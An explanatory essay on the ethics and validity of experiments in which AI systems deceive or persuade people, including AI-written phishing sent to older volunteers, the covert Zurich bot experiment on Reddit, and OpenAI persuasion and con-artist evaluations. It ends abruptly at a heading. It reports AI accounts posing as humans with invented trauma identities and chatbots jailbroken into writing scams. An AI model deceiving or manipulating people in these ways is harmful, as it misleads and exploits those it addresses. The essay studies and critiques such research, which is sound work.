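# Field experiments that deceive people with AI: ethics and validity

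## What these experiments are and the words used to judge them

Researchers, employers, AI companies and journalists run experiments in which an AI system tries to trick or persuade real people, often without telling them the whole truth. They mostly want to find out how much damage a criminal or propagandist could do with the same tools. Anyone deciding whether to approve such an experiment or believe its result needs to know whether the organisers treated people rightly and measured the danger they meant to measure.

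Thomas Gan, an 85-year-old retired physician in southern California, volunteered for what its organisers described as a behavioural study on emails. One of the emails he received offered older people a discount on groceries and household services. He clicked the link and landed on a page explaining that the email was part of a study. The discount did not exist, and Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, had written the email. "I don't really need a discount," said Gan, who could not explain why he had clicked. Reuters reported his story in an investigation that the insurance news site Carrier Management (2025) republished.

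Gan was one of 108 older volunteers. Reuters reporters had several chatbots write scam emails and chose the nine that seemed most likely to fool someone. Fred Heiding, a phishing researcher at Harvard University, then sent each volunteer one to three of them. Heiding and Lermen (2025) reported in their academic account of the study, *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, that 12 volunteers (11%) clicked, a rate of about 4.5% across the 268 emails. All 108 had consented to a study on emails. The terms below help answer questions such as whether that counts as consent to a phishing test.

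### Three families of experiment

The experiments fall into three families, which differ in what the researcher counts at the end.

In a phishing experiment, the researcher sends people imitation scam messages and counts responses such as clicking a link or typing in a password. Bulk phishing means sending everyone the same message, while spear phishing means tailoring the message to one person. AI matters largely because it makes tailoring cheap. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, spent about three cents per email to have AI models look up university employees on the web and write to each one individually.

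In a persuasion experiment, an AI system argues with people and the researcher measures how much their opinions change. For instance, *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) describes studies in which a chatbot made the case for conspiracy theories to volunteers.

In an impersonation experiment, an AI system poses as a human, and the researcher measures whether people notice or how they treat it when they believe it is a person. *Bots as Virtual Confederates* (2016) calls such programs "confedabots", after the confederates in psychology experiments, who are actors posing as ordinary participants.

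Real studies mix these. A phishing email usually carries the name of an invented human sender, and in the covert experiment that University of Zurich researchers ran on the discussion site Reddit, AI accounts posed as people to change users' minds.

### What a participant can be wrong about

Deception means causing participants to believe something false, while concealment means leaving information out without stating anything false. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) did both in *Evaluating large language models’ ability to automate spear phishing*. They told the 101 people they recruited around universities to expect "targeted marketing emails", which was untrue, and did not mention that they would record who clicked.

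Participants can have false beliefs about who the other party is, what the study is for, whether the content is true, or whether there is a study at all. Gan knew there was a study but was wrong about the sender, the purpose and the discount.

Impersonation research most obviously deceives people about whether they are talking to a human or an AI, but researchers can study human-like chatbots without lying about that. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) told people in advance that they would talk to an AI that mimics human behaviour, and hid only the AI's conversational strategies. In a milder deception, *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) showed people pre-generated answers with a typing animation that made the AI seem to reply live.

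Researchers most readily hide a study's purpose, sometimes by describing it too vaguely to be false. In *Phishing vulnerability compounded by older age*, a study without AI, the researchers told participants that it concerned how well they "understand themselves and others", then sent simulated phishing to their personal accounts. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), participants learned only at the end that the chatbot had a hidden incentive and that the research goal was to study covert influence.

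Researchers can give participants false content while being honest about everything else. Participants in the typing-animation study knew that an AI had produced the answers, but not that the researchers had made some of them false on purpose. The conspiracy researchers, by contrast, warned in their consent form that some information might be inaccurate, and they also did not hide that the other party was an AI.

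Hiding the existence of a study takes away the most choice, because people who know about a study can at least refuse or drop out. Baillon, de Bruin and colleagues (2019), in *Informing, simulating experience, or both*, sent fake phishing emails to 10,929 employees of a Dutch ministry, who learned of the experiment only afterwards. Researchers who study hiring have long done something similar. In *Do black lives matter to employers?*, for example, employers did not know they were in an experiment.

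### Consent, debriefing and risk

Informed consent is agreement to take part after learning what the study involves. No definition is universally accepted, but *A Scenario Analysis of Ethical Issues in Dark Patterns and Their Research* (2025) lists the usual parts: full disclosure, participants who understand what is disclosed, voluntary agreement, and the option to withdraw at any time. Heiding's university volunteers agreed voluntarily but without full disclosure.

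Some researchers try to close that gap with authorised deception, in which people agree beforehand to be misled in some unspecified way. The term can be used loosely. The ethics statement of *The Hidden Puppet Master* uses it, but describes consent to the study's procedures and a full explanation afterwards, and mentions no advance warning that the researchers would withhold something. The conspiracy study's warning about inaccurate information is closer to the strict meaning.

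Debriefing means telling participants the truth afterwards, correcting false beliefs and, in good practice, letting them withdraw their data. The chatbot-agenda team revealed the hidden strategies in stages during an interview and offered people the chance to withdraw their data or keep a copy. The quality of debriefing varies a lot. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing* (2024), a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), ended by telling participants that some of the AI's feedback "was simply deceptive". That sentence alone doesn't tell them which feedback was misleading. Before participants left, the conspiracy researchers gave a structured correction to everyone who had heard the AI argue for a conspiracy. In Gan's study, the explanation appeared when someone clicked. Neither the paper's ethics section nor Reuters' methods note mentions a debriefing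 for the 96 people who never clicked.

An ethics committee, called an institutional review board or IRB in the US, reviews research on people before it starts. Harvard's committee approved the study that Gan joined. A committee can grant a waiver or alteration of consent, which lets researchers skip consent or leave out some of the information. Many of these exceptions require that the study pose only minimal risk. US regulations, quoted in the University of Nevada, Reno's *351. Research Risks*, define minimal risk as harm or discomfort no more likely and no greater than people ordinarily encounter in daily life or in routine examinations.

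Phishing fits this definition awkwardly because scams reach most inboxes anyway, so a harmless imitation can count as part of daily life. Czybik and colleagues similarly justified testing employees without consent by arguing that the study added minimal risk, since the university's mandatory security training would have sent them generic phishing emails regardless. Their argument is reasonable for the emails but weaker for the web searches and personal profiles, which a generic password-reset email does not need.

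### Two kinds of validity

A field experiment takes place in people's ordinary surroundings, such as their inbox. Czybik and colleagues ran one on 7,741 employees of a German university. A laboratory proxy is a controlled substitute. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) had one group of participants rate three AI-written spear-phishing emails and another rate three real ones from an industry collection, with two harmless emails mixed into each set. The researchers hid the focus on AI to avoid priming participants. People who guess what an experimenter is looking for may change their behaviour, which is called a demand effect. Even without one, raters pay attention to emails in a way that busy people do not. Baillon and colleagues preferred the field because in a laboratory everyone has the possibility of phishing in mind and the distractions of a working day are missing.

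Construct validity is whether a study's measurements represent what the researchers want to study. Heiding and Lermen wrote that the AI emails "compromised" 11% of their volunteers, but they measured clicks, and nobody lost any money. The number of people who suffer a loss can be much smaller than the number who click. In the Dutch ministry, about a third of untrained employees clicked, while 22% gave away their password.

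External validity is whether a result holds for other people, settings, times and AI models. Heiding's university study used emails from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an AI model from Anthropic. The team had posted its results by December 2024, in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, but the journal version appeared in February 2026, so it describes what an older model could do to people around universities. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends treating any single study as information about one specific configuration, not about AI in general.

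The two are easy to confuse, and *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) separates them with some notation. Write τ(a, y; ψ) for the effect of a treatment a on an outcome y in a setup ψ. A stand-in treatment a′ has construct validity if

τ(a′, y; ψ) = τ(a, y; ψ),

so that swapping it in leaves the effect unchanged. A parallel condition covers stand-in outcomes. (The paper concerns experiments on AI models, where ψ is the recipe for building the model, but the idea carries over.) Counting clicks instead of frauds changes y, and so changes the question. Moving the same test from a German university to a Californian computer club changes ψ and keeps the question, which makes it a matter of external validity. The equality is also stricter than some purposes need. Someone who only wants to know whether AI emails beat human ones can make do with clicks, provided that a click leads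 to fraud equally often in both groups.

Even when a study has a known validity problem, it may be unclear whether its result is too high or too low. Heiding and Lermen thought their 11% might be too low because the volunteers knew about the email study and received several messages within a few days. Reuters warned in its methods note that the figure might be too high because the team had picked the most persuasive emails. Both explanations are plausible, and the data don't show which effect was larger.

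### Who runs these tests, and who reviews them

Universities publish most of the studies above, and an ethics committee reviews them beforehand if the university has one. Sen, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues (2025) write in *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies* that such review is much more common in North America than elsewhere. In Czybik's study, neither the German university nor the researchers' own institute had an ethics committee.

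Employers and security firms test far more people. The security company Proofpoint reports that its clients sent millions of test scam emails to their own staff in 2024. The employer's management approves such tests, sometimes together with a staff council and data protection officers, as at the German university. If the test is also research, an outside committee may have to approve it too. *Cognitive Dissonance–Based Priming Intervention* describes a phishing simulation at a Norwegian hospital that was cleared by the hospital, the regional medical ethics committees and the national research data centre.

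AI companies test their own models. According to Reuters, OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 mentions a tester who used the model to draft phishing emails aimed at a company's employees. Reuters does not mention a reviewer or say whether anyone received the emails. US federal rules mainly cover research that the government conducts or funds, so a company testing its own product can often choose its own reviewer. Government evaluators rely on their department's procedures or a partner university's committee for review.

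Journalists answer to their editors. Reuters' test also went before Harvard's committee because Heiding was a partner in it.

### Why honesty and accuracy are not a simple trade

Heiding and colleagues gave the standard reason for misleading people, which was that a sign-up form mentioning phishing and click tracking would have made participants suspicious and skewed the results. The Dutch experiment gives a rough idea of how large this effect is. Three emails with infographics about phishing, sent over the weeks before the test, cut the share of employees who clicked by 7 percentage points, from about a third. Those emails warned about phishing in general, not about a coming test, so announcing the test might have reduced clicks more. But without an announcement, employees at the ministry had no chance to refuse.

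The case for limiting people's right to choose for the sake of accurate measurement rests on what the study will teach. Under US rules, risks must be reasonable in relation to the importance of the expected knowledge, and Sen and colleagues list a sound scientific rationale among the standards for any study that deliberately exposes people to something harmful. A study that cannot answer its question provides no knowledge to weigh against even a small harm. Critics in the University of Melbourne's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded* said the Reddit experiment had this problem because the researchers did not control for bots, so the AI may partly have been persuading other AI.

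The same deception can also be worth it for one question and not for another. Heiding's university study had about 25 people in each group, enough to show that tailored emails drew many more clicks than ordinary spam but too few to show that AI matches human experts. AI and the experts scored the same, but with groups that small the data would also fit a gap of 25 points in either direction.

Deception can also distort measurement. *Bots as Virtual Confederates* reports that economists object to it mainly because people who expect to be deceived behave differently in later experiments, including experiments that don't deceive anyone.

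Telling people something does not always ruin a study. Czybik and colleagues had to announce the phishing training in advance because the university's administration and personnel council insisted. They treated the click rate as a lower bound, which is reasonable and still useful, since even the warned employees clicked on 10% of the AI-tailored emails. The bound helps less with their main comparison, in which tailored emails drew almost three times as many clicks as generic ones. The warning may have widened that gap by helping employees spot stock password-reset emails more than emails about their own research.

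## Choosing between a live test and a substitute

Researchers can learn something useful without fully deceiving people, as Czybik and colleagues did when they had to warn their participants. To choose a design, it helps to write down the claim the study must support and ask which part of it depends on participants being unaware.

### Breaking up the claim

Take the claim that AI raises the success of fraud against older people. It bundles several smaller claims that need different evidence:

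- Chatbots will write usable scam messages. Researchers can check this without participants, as Reuters did.
- Those messages work better than the ones criminals already send. "Raises" implies a comparison, so a study needs messages from human scammers too. Gan and the other volunteers received only chatbot emails, so their click rate can't support this part.
- Older people act on the messages in ordinary life.
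- Acting on them costs people money. Researchers can't let participants lose their savings, so this evidence has to come from records of real fraud.
- Criminals actually use AI this way, which investigators can establish but an experiment can't.

Only the claim about ordinary life requires unaware participants, and they need only be unaware that the message in front of them is a test. They can know that a study is running, as Gan did.

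Hiding that much avoids the suspicion that worried Heiding and colleagues. *SOK* (2019), a review of phishing research, describes an experiment with 117 people in which those who knew the study was about phishing detected it better. In *Falling for Phishing* (2021), the researchers told university students the topic from the start and expected this to have made them much more vigilant than usual. Vigilance distorts some measurements more than others, though. If it halves the clicks on both AI-written and human-written emails, both click rates are too low but the ratio between them is still right.

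The designs below run from the least to the most deceptive.

### Existing data

Researchers who reanalyse old data don't have to deceive anyone new. A popular source is r/ChangeMyView, the Reddit forum where the University of Zurich team ran its covert experiment. Users post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind. *I understand your perspective* (2026) uses an archive of 20,626 posts and about 1.26 million comments from before 2016, so no language model could have written them. The archive records real people changing their minds, which makes it a good human baseline, but it contains no evidence about AI.

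Sometimes the old data come from someone else's deception. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed 1,532 comments that the Zurich team's AI accounts had posted. In 43% of them, the AI claimed an identity or personal experience of its own. The released data don't show which model wrote each comment or which experimental condition it belonged to, so Jaidka and Ahmed could describe the AI's tactics but not compare the models and strategies behind them.

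Researchers can also add new AI text to old data. OpenAI's *o3 mini system card*, the safety report for a model released in 2025, describes a persuasion test of this kind. OpenAI collected ChangeMyView posts and persuasive replies that people had written to them, and had its models reply to posts from the forum. Human evaluators then graded the replies for persuasiveness from 1 to 5. From 3,000 evaluations, OpenAI estimated that a randomly chosen reply from GPT-4o, o1 or o3-mini, all now old models, had a roughly 80–90% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen human one.

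The test didn't expose any forum users to AI, but it also didn't measure whether anyone changed their mind. The evaluators hadn't written the posts and didn't necessarily hold the views in them. For example, one post argues that visitors should take their shoes off by default, and an evaluator with no opinion on this could give a reply top marks without changing their mind. A delta, by contrast, means that the person who held the view has reconsidered it.

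### Simulated people

An AI model can also play the target. In MakeMePay, another test in the same report, one model plays a con artist and another, GPT-4o, plays someone who has just received $100 and should use it rationally. Before OpenAI applied its safety measures, o3-mini, as the con artist, got a payment in 79% of conversations but only 9% of the available money, or about $11 per payment on average. This is about as close as a test can get to a fraud experiment without a victim. But OpenAI reports no comparison with people, so the 79% measures how readily GPT-4o hands over money in a role play, which may have little to do with how readily an 85-year-old does.

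Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, tried to check simulated people against real ones. They had volunteers discuss claims such as "Social media are making people stupid" with GPT-5, and tracked how far the volunteers agreed as the conversation went on. They then built a simulated target around a Bayesian network, which is a set of beliefs linked by probabilities. The network contains the claim under discussion and a few beliefs that support it. At each turn:

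1. A language model splits the persuader's message into separate arguments.
2. The program treats each argument as evidence and nudges the relevant beliefs up or down.
3. A language model writes a reply that fits the updated beliefs.

An AI judge then rated how human the conversations looked, from 0 to 100. Real people scored 80.0, the network-based target 81.3, and an ordinary language model playing the target 64.7.

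The more worrying result came from a persuader that only repeated, every turn, that the claim was true or false. On a belief scale from 0 to 1, this moved the ordinary simulated target 0.076 more than GPT-5's arguments did. In one conversation about whether governments should have the right to censor the internet, repetition raised the target's belief from 0.03 to 0.92, while GPT-5 barely changed it. Repetition moved the network-based target less than arguments did. As a result, the repeating persuader ranked second of six against the ordinary target, ahead of most of the leading AI models tested, and last against the network-based one. An AI company that relied on the ordinary kind could easily misjudge which of its models is the most persuasive.

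This doesn't establish that the network-based target is a good stand-in for people. An AI did the judging, and the researchers ran the repetition test only on simulated targets. They assumed that people would resist mere repetition, which seems reasonable. In a harder test with 76 people and a single claim, they checked how well each simulator predicted each person's beliefs after a conversation. The average error was 0.143 for the network-based target and 0.145 for the ordinary one, a difference too small to show that either is better.

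Validating a simulator also requires real people, and researchers may have to conceal something from them. Moore and colleagues told their volunteers only after the experiment that they had been talking to an AI. A simulator that does well on opinions about social media has still not been validated for older people reading scam emails. For now, simulated targets seem most useful for deciding which messages or models are worth testing on people, which can reduce the number of people researchers need to deceive.

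### People who know the messages are simulated

In *Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026), 180 working adults in the US judged phishing emails about their own jobs. Each person gave their employer, job title and responsibilities, a coworker's first name, and a project they shared with that coworker. GPT-4o then wrote each person eight emails, two at each of four levels of personal detail. The consent page described the emails as simulated phishing written by AI. Participants rated how convincing each email was from 0 to 100 and chose whether they would open the link, investigate, delete the email or report it.

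Across 1,436 ratings, the average score rose from 56.6 for emails that mentioned only the workplace to 64.3 for emails that also used the person's name, role, coworker and project. The share of "open the link" answers rose from 31.9% to 43.0%. At the two levels of personal detail in between, that share didn't clearly differ from the share for workplace-only emails.

Francia and colleagues chose this design because a live version would have sent highly personal deceptive emails into real workplaces, putting coworkers and employers at risk as well as the recipients. The survey also collected people's reasons for their responses, which click data lack. One participant became suspicious because an email mentioned lesson plans, which they don't write.

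The stated clicks are hard to interpret, however. Participants chose to open the link for 37% of emails they knew were simulated phishing. Presumably many were guessing what they would do if they didn't know. In Czybik and colleagues' study, employees clicked on 10% of AI-tailored emails in their real inboxes, although the studies differ in too many ways for a direct comparison. The survey also had no "ignore" option, and it included no genuine emails, so it can't show whether people tell phishing from ordinary mail.

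The comparison between the levels is more trustworthy because each person rated emails from all four. It would still be biased if knowing about the simulation affected ratings more at some levels than at others, and it may have. In an inbox, a stranger's email that names your current project seems to come from a colleague. Participants in the survey had typed in the project themselves a few minutes earlier, so the survey could understate the effect of personal detail.

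*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* disclosed less to its raters, but the emails they read were not written about them. The researchers had five AI models write 17,916 emails based on the public Instagram posts of 200 people, and collected 3,937 real spear-phishing emails for comparison. They considered it ethically problematic to test the AI emails on the people whose posts were used, so they showed a sample to 70 other volunteers. On a five-point scale, the volunteers rated the AI emails 2.75 for suspiciousness and the real phishing emails 4.44.

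That is a big difference, and the AI emails were even rated slightly less suspicious than the harmless emails in the same set, which scored 3.11. But one of the AI emails wished a woman called Barbara a happy birthday, and only Barbara can be fooled by it because it really is her birthday, while anyone else can judge only whether it looks personal. The comparison emails probably also made the AI look better than it should, because they came from phishing reports, which leave out messages that nobody noticed.

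These substitutes raise ethical problems too. Francia and colleagues sent coworkers' first names to OpenAI's servers, and the 200 Instagram users didn't volunteer.

### Volunteers who do not know the purpose

Researchers can get closer to ordinary behaviour by recruiting volunteers and hiding what the study is about. In *Revisiting Email Spoofing Attacks* (2018), 425 online workers played an employee handling a company's email, and the researchers told them the survey was about email habits. This avoids prompting people to think about phishing, but the workers were role-playing and had no job or money at stake.

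A stronger version runs the test inside something that people really use. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, recruited US registered voters to use a chatbot platform they had built. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against the user's own view on universal basic income whenever it could raise the topic naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot. At the end, one of these two groups also had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income inside a survey, as in most research on AI persuasion.

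Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's answers vary). The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no vote about a basic income of $1,500 a month, the hidden persuasion would produce a shift of 1 percentage point and the open conversation a shift of 21.

The survey accurately measured how persuasive AI is once someone is discussing the topic with it, but it would have been badly misleading about how much a chatbot changes people's views in everyday use. In a survey, the researchers supply the conversation. On the platform, the chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations and never raised it with four in ten people, even though the researchers added features partway through to create more openings. Low exposure only partly explains the difference. Velez and colleagues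 estimated an effect of only 0.068 standard deviations even among people the chatbot did reach, since a passing mention is a weaker treatment than a whole conversation.

Nobody could have learned this from ratings, and the researchers didn't need to hide the study to learn it. Participants knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasive information, which may have made them more resistant. But the researchers also paid them to hold at least ten conversations a week, which probably gave the chatbot more chances to persuade them than it would normally have.

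The equivalent for fraud is the study that Gan joined. It can't measure the behavior of people who would never volunteer for a study on emails.

### People who do not know there is a study

Unannounced exposure includes people who would not volunteer for a study, and it removes any extra caution that comes from knowing about one. The experiment at the Dutch ministry could therefore estimate how the whole workforce responds to phishing, not only the employees who like taking part in research.

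A live test suits the claim about older people less well. An employer can decide to test its own email system, but nobody has that authority over retired people's personal inboxes. A live test also gets no closer to measuring lost money than Gan's study did. It gives a better estimate for people who don't volunteer, but it takes away everyone's chance to refuse.

The table matches what a study needs to find out with the least deceptive design that can do the job.

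| What the study must find out | Least deceptive design | What people don't know | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| How people persuaded each other before AI, or which tactics an AI used in a past case | Existing data | Nothing new | What AI would do to people now |
| Which models or messages are worth testing on people | Simulated targets, checked against people | Nothing, apart from any concealment in the check | Whether people respond as the simulation does |
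| Which messages seem more convincing, and why | Ratings of messages known to be simulated | Sometimes who wrote them | Whether anyone would act on them |
| Whether people act on a message when off guard, or how often persuasion reaches them | Consented exposure with the purpose hidden | The purpose, and which messages are tests | How people who don't volunteer behave |
| How a whole workforce or community responds | Unannounced exposure | That there is a study | Whether people would lose money |

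### Is there an adequate alternative?

Deceiving participants is usually allowed only when no adequate alternative exists. Almost any live test can meet this condition on paper if its designers word the question narrowly enough, because only unsuspecting people can show how unsuspecting people behave. The condition is stricter when "adequate" means good enough for the decision that the study will inform. Proposers should then have to name that decision, describe the best design that deceives people less, and give evidence that the alternative design's errors could change the decision.

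Suppose a team wants to send unannounced scam emails to retired people to show that AI writes more convincing scams than criminals do. The proposal fails, because raters can compare the two kinds of email without being deceived about the study. Now suppose a charity needs to know which scams its older members fall for, so that it can warn them. Ratings are weak evidence for this, because people answered oddly when they knew the emails were phishing. A study would pass if volunteers agreed to receive emails without knowing which ones were tests. An unannounced study would still fail, unless the team had evidence that volunteers fall for different scams than other people do.

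The Zurich researchers behind the Reddit experiment argued that revealing the use of AI "would have rendered the study unfeasible", according to the forum's moderators (CMV Mod Team, 2025, *META*). The moderators replied that OpenAI had done similar research with a downloaded copy of the forum's data, without experimenting on people who hadn't consented.

I don't think OpenAI's test was an adequate alternative, at least for the researchers' question, which was whether AI changes the minds of people who hold a view. OpenAI had strangers grade arguments, and the results from Velez and colleagues are a good reason not to treat the two as the same.

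But the researchers also had to rule out the designs between OpenAI's and their own. They could have tried a bot that disclosed it was AI. In *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025) found that their bot broadened the range of arguments even when they disclosed that it was AI. This was not an effect on people's opinions, so disclosure might still have weakened persuasion, but the researchers could have measured by how much. They could also have recruited volunteers for a discussion platform without telling them which participants were AI. This would have been slower and more expensive, and the volunteers might have argued differently from ordinary Reddit users, but these drawbacks don't make a study unfeasible.

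The researchers could also have asked the moderators. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, a moderator said the forum is happy to give researchers data and help, especially if they get in touch beforehand. The moderators say they would have turned this experiment down. An expected refusal is a reason to redesign the study or run it elsewhere, not evidence that no alternative exists. Going by the explanation the moderators published, the proposal fails.

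## Deciding whether the deception can be justified

Ruling out the gentler designs shows that a study needs deception. The researchers still have to show that they may deceive people, and the usual defence goes like this:

1. The knowledge matters.
2. Researchers can't get it without deception.
3. The risk to each participant is minimal.
4. Participants would not object if someone asked them.
5. So the deception is acceptable.

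*Do black lives matter to employers?* makes roughly the first three claims about its hiring experiment. The claim about objections resembles a rule in Oregon State University's *Research Involving Deception* that researchers should not deceive people about anything that would affect their willingness to take part. The legal conditions for waiving consent overlap with this argument, but a study can meet them even if its justification for the deception is weak.

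### Value and necessity

Almost any study of AI fraud or manipulation can claim an important topic, but it is harder to show that the result would change what someone believes or does. Velez and colleagues had a good case because it was unclear whether the large effects found in surveys would persist in ordinary use. The case would be weaker for another study showing that people click on AI-written emails, since Heiding's and Czybik's teams have already shown this.

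People can also use the knowledge to do harm. The social psychologist Herbert Kelman (1972), in *The Rights of the Subject in Social Research*, described the fear that research would supply tools for manipulating people, which some groups would use at the expense of others. For example, an experiment that ranks scam tactics by how many people fell for them is useful to fraudsters as well as fraud investigators.

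The argument that deception is necessary is often weaker than it looks, because a study may need participants to hold one false belief but not the others that come with it. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), participants agreed to take part and then talked to either a human or an AI. The researchers didn't tell them which, but didn't lie about it either. In their review *Deception in Experiments*, Hertwig and Ortmann, long-time critics of the practice, found that psychologists and economists broadly agree that leaving out a study's hypotheses does not count as deception.

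Withholding information is more deceptive when it exploits something people take for granted. On a forum that bans undisclosed bots, users reasonably assume that a reply comes from a person, so failing to disclose an AI account misleads them as reliably as a lie would. The Zurich team's AI accounts on Reddit also posted outright lies. Jaidka and Ahmed list several complaints, including that the accounts claimed professional and trauma-linked identities. A study of whether AI can change minds doesn't need an AI that claims to have survived a trauma. If the team wanted to know how well an AI persuades when it lies about its past, the team had to justify that lie separately.

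A general warning may also distort results less than researchers fear. Hertwig and Ortmann found eight studies that made participants expect deception. Participants often behaved differently when they learned the true purpose or heard that they would definitely be deceived. When they heard only that some deception might happen, they behaved like participants who weren't warned. These were mostly psychology experiments from decades ago, and a warning may affect a phishing test more. But a team that recruits volunteers and says it can't warn them at all should explain why this evidence doesn't apply.

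### Risk, and what criminals already do

Nobody loses their savings to a test phishing email with a harmless link. In a persuasion experiment, however, the effect researchers want to measure can itself be the harm. In a side experiment, Velez and colleagues had a chatbot present social media favourably. This moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.101 remained three weeks later. A slightly more favourable view of Instagram does little damage, but a lasting change in what someone believes about a vaccine could be harmful.

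Even a survey can strengthen belief in conspiracy theories. Sen and colleagues describe an experiment by Clifford and Sullivan, who asked a panel 18 questions about conspiracy theories and followed people over several weeks. Conspiracy beliefs rose by 3%, but the rise mostly disappeared when the questions let people choose between the conspiracy and another explanation. Sen and colleagues add that few misinformation studies follow participants for long, and a team that never checked for harm can't cite a lack of complaints as evidence of safety.

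Researchers often argue, as Czybik and colleagues did, that a study adds little risk because something similar would have happened to people anyway. In *Promoting engagement with social fact-checks online*, researchers used Twitter accounts to send users corrections without telling them about the experiment. They argued that this added little risk because people are often wrong about who runs a Twitter account. A committee at MIT agreed to waive consent.

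For phishing, this is a good argument about one kind of risk. If someone receives 50 scam emails a month, one harmless imitation adds 2% to that number and nothing to their expected financial loss. The argument doesn't cover things the experiment does that criminals don't, such as giving an employer a record of who clicked.

The argument that people already receive such scams is also hard to reconcile with the claim that the study would produce important knowledge. If AI-written scams are new enough to need a study, people are not yet used to receiving them, and if they are already routine, records of real fraud may answer the question. A team can resolve this by showing that the scams are common but poorly measured. That is plausible for AI phishing in 2026, but the team still has to show it.

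The argument that participants already face similar risks also most easily justifies testing the people whom criminals target most. Medical researchers face the same problem where a disease is widespread. Sen and colleagues point out that deliberately infecting someone there adds little to the risk they already face, although their total risk is high. They say researchers should exclude people whose high risk comes from social injustice, because enrolling them could exploit their vulnerability. By analogy, researchers have reason to take extra care with older people because scammers target them.

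Researchers can use background risk to measure how much harm a study adds, but it doesn't justify adding that harm. For example, the presence of pickpockets at a station doesn't entitle a researcher to take people's wallets and hand them back.

### Deception as a wrong in itself

The wallet example shows the difference between harming someone and wronging them. Brian Schrag's commentary on *Do the Ends Justify the Means?* applies that distinction to experiments that deceive people. Someone who enjoys talking to an AI they believe is a person may not be harmed, but the researchers have still decided for them what they are taking part in.

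Kelman (1967), in *Human use of human subjects*, argued that deception raises serious ethical issues in itself because of how it uses people. He didn't want to ban it, because he thought researchers probably couldn't study many significant problems without it. The psychologist Diana Baumrind went further in 1985 and opposed intentional deception even where nobody could point to an injury, though she accepted that withholding some information is different. Some researchers who deceive people agree that deception can wrong them without injuring them. *How Should Debriefing Be Undertaken in Web-Based Studies?* describes the loss of informed consent as "a profound harm in itself", although its participants were exposed to no other risk.

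Defenders of deceptive research have tried to say which deceptions respect people's right to decide whether to take part. Wilson (2014), in *Counterfactual Consent and the Use of Deception in Research*, examines two attempts. In one, Rachel Zuraw argued that people who are wrong only about a study's goals can still decide whether to join, while people who don't know there is a study cannot. On this view, Gan's study is acceptable and the Reddit experiment is not.

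Wilson replied that a lie about a study's goals can be just as bad. Suppose someone would join a study only if it were about cancer. Researchers who know this and falsely tell her that their study is about cancer have taken the decision away from her. The same could happen in an AI study to someone who would help prevent fraud but would refuse to help a company make its chatbot more persuasive.

The second attempt is C. D. Herrera's proposal that people agree in advance to incomplete or false information. Wilson thinks this is a step in the right direction, but that it can't sort good from bad among studies whose participants can't be asked. He proposes counterfactual consent, which a person gives when two conditions hold:

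- They consent.
- They are not ignorant of any fact that would have made them refuse.

Gan met the first condition when he joined a study on emails. He met the second only if he would still have joined had he known that the emails would be imitation scams. Hiding the colour of the link would be harmless by this test, but hiding that a chatbot wrote the emails might matter to some volunteers.

Wilson's test is better than asking whether a lie was big or small. Its weakness is that researchers usually have to guess the answer, and they want the study to go ahead.

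### Trust in later research

Economists worry that when one team deceives participants, it gets its result but harms every later team. *Experimental Economics' Inconsistent Ban on Deception* (2015) calls this the "argument from public bads." Economics journals almost never publish experiments that involve explicit deception.

Deceptive experiments could lead people to doubt real emergencies. Hertwig and Ortmann describe a mock jury study in which a juror had a real epileptic seizure. Three of the five other jurors wondered whether it was staged, and two looked for hidden observers while helping. The only one who helped promptly had never taken a psychology course. Forum users who have learned that trauma stories sometimes come from AI experiments might similarly doubt a real survivor.

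*To deceive or not to deceive* (Jamison, Karlan and Schechter, 2008) tested the economists' worry. The researchers recruited 261 people at a laboratory in Berkeley to play a money game with a partner. They secretly paired 129 of them with a computer program and told them so at the end of the session. A few weeks later, a different researcher invited everyone to another experiment.

| | Deceived | Not deceived |
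|---|---|---|
| Came back, all participants | 51% | 58% |
| Came back, women | 43% | 66% |
| Came back, men | 65% | 48% |
| Gave inconsistent answers about gambles | 14% | 3% |

Chance could explain the overall difference in who came back. Only the difference in return rates among women remained statistically significant after a strict correction for the number of comparisons. Jamison and colleagues had also predicted that deceived people would suspect another hidden computer, and so share less money and cooperate less, but they found no clear overall difference in sharing or cooperation. They concluded that the results gave "qualified support" to the ban.

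According to the Psychonomic Society's *To deceive or not to deceive*, Krasnow, Howard and Eisenbruch (2019) gave more than 600 people similar tasks without deceiving anyone. People who had experienced deception before were no more suspicious than others, and suspicious people behaved much like trusting ones. The data favoured no effect on behaviour by more than 30 to 1.

Suspicion seems to affect results more when the behaviour under study is embarrassing. In 10 of the 14 conformity studies that Hertwig and Ortmann reviewed, participants who suspected a trick conformed less, and in the other four suspicion made no significant difference. Clicking on a scam or falling for a bad argument is closer to conforming than to sharing money, so AI experiments are probably relatively vulnerable to suspicion.

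None of this makes a strong case for a total ban. But Jamison and colleagues used a mild form of almost the same lie that impersonation experiments use, since their program only sent numbers. Discovering that a sympathetic correspondent was an AI could leave a stronger impression, and people outside a laboratory haven't agreed to take part in an experiment that might surprise them.

### Harm to a community

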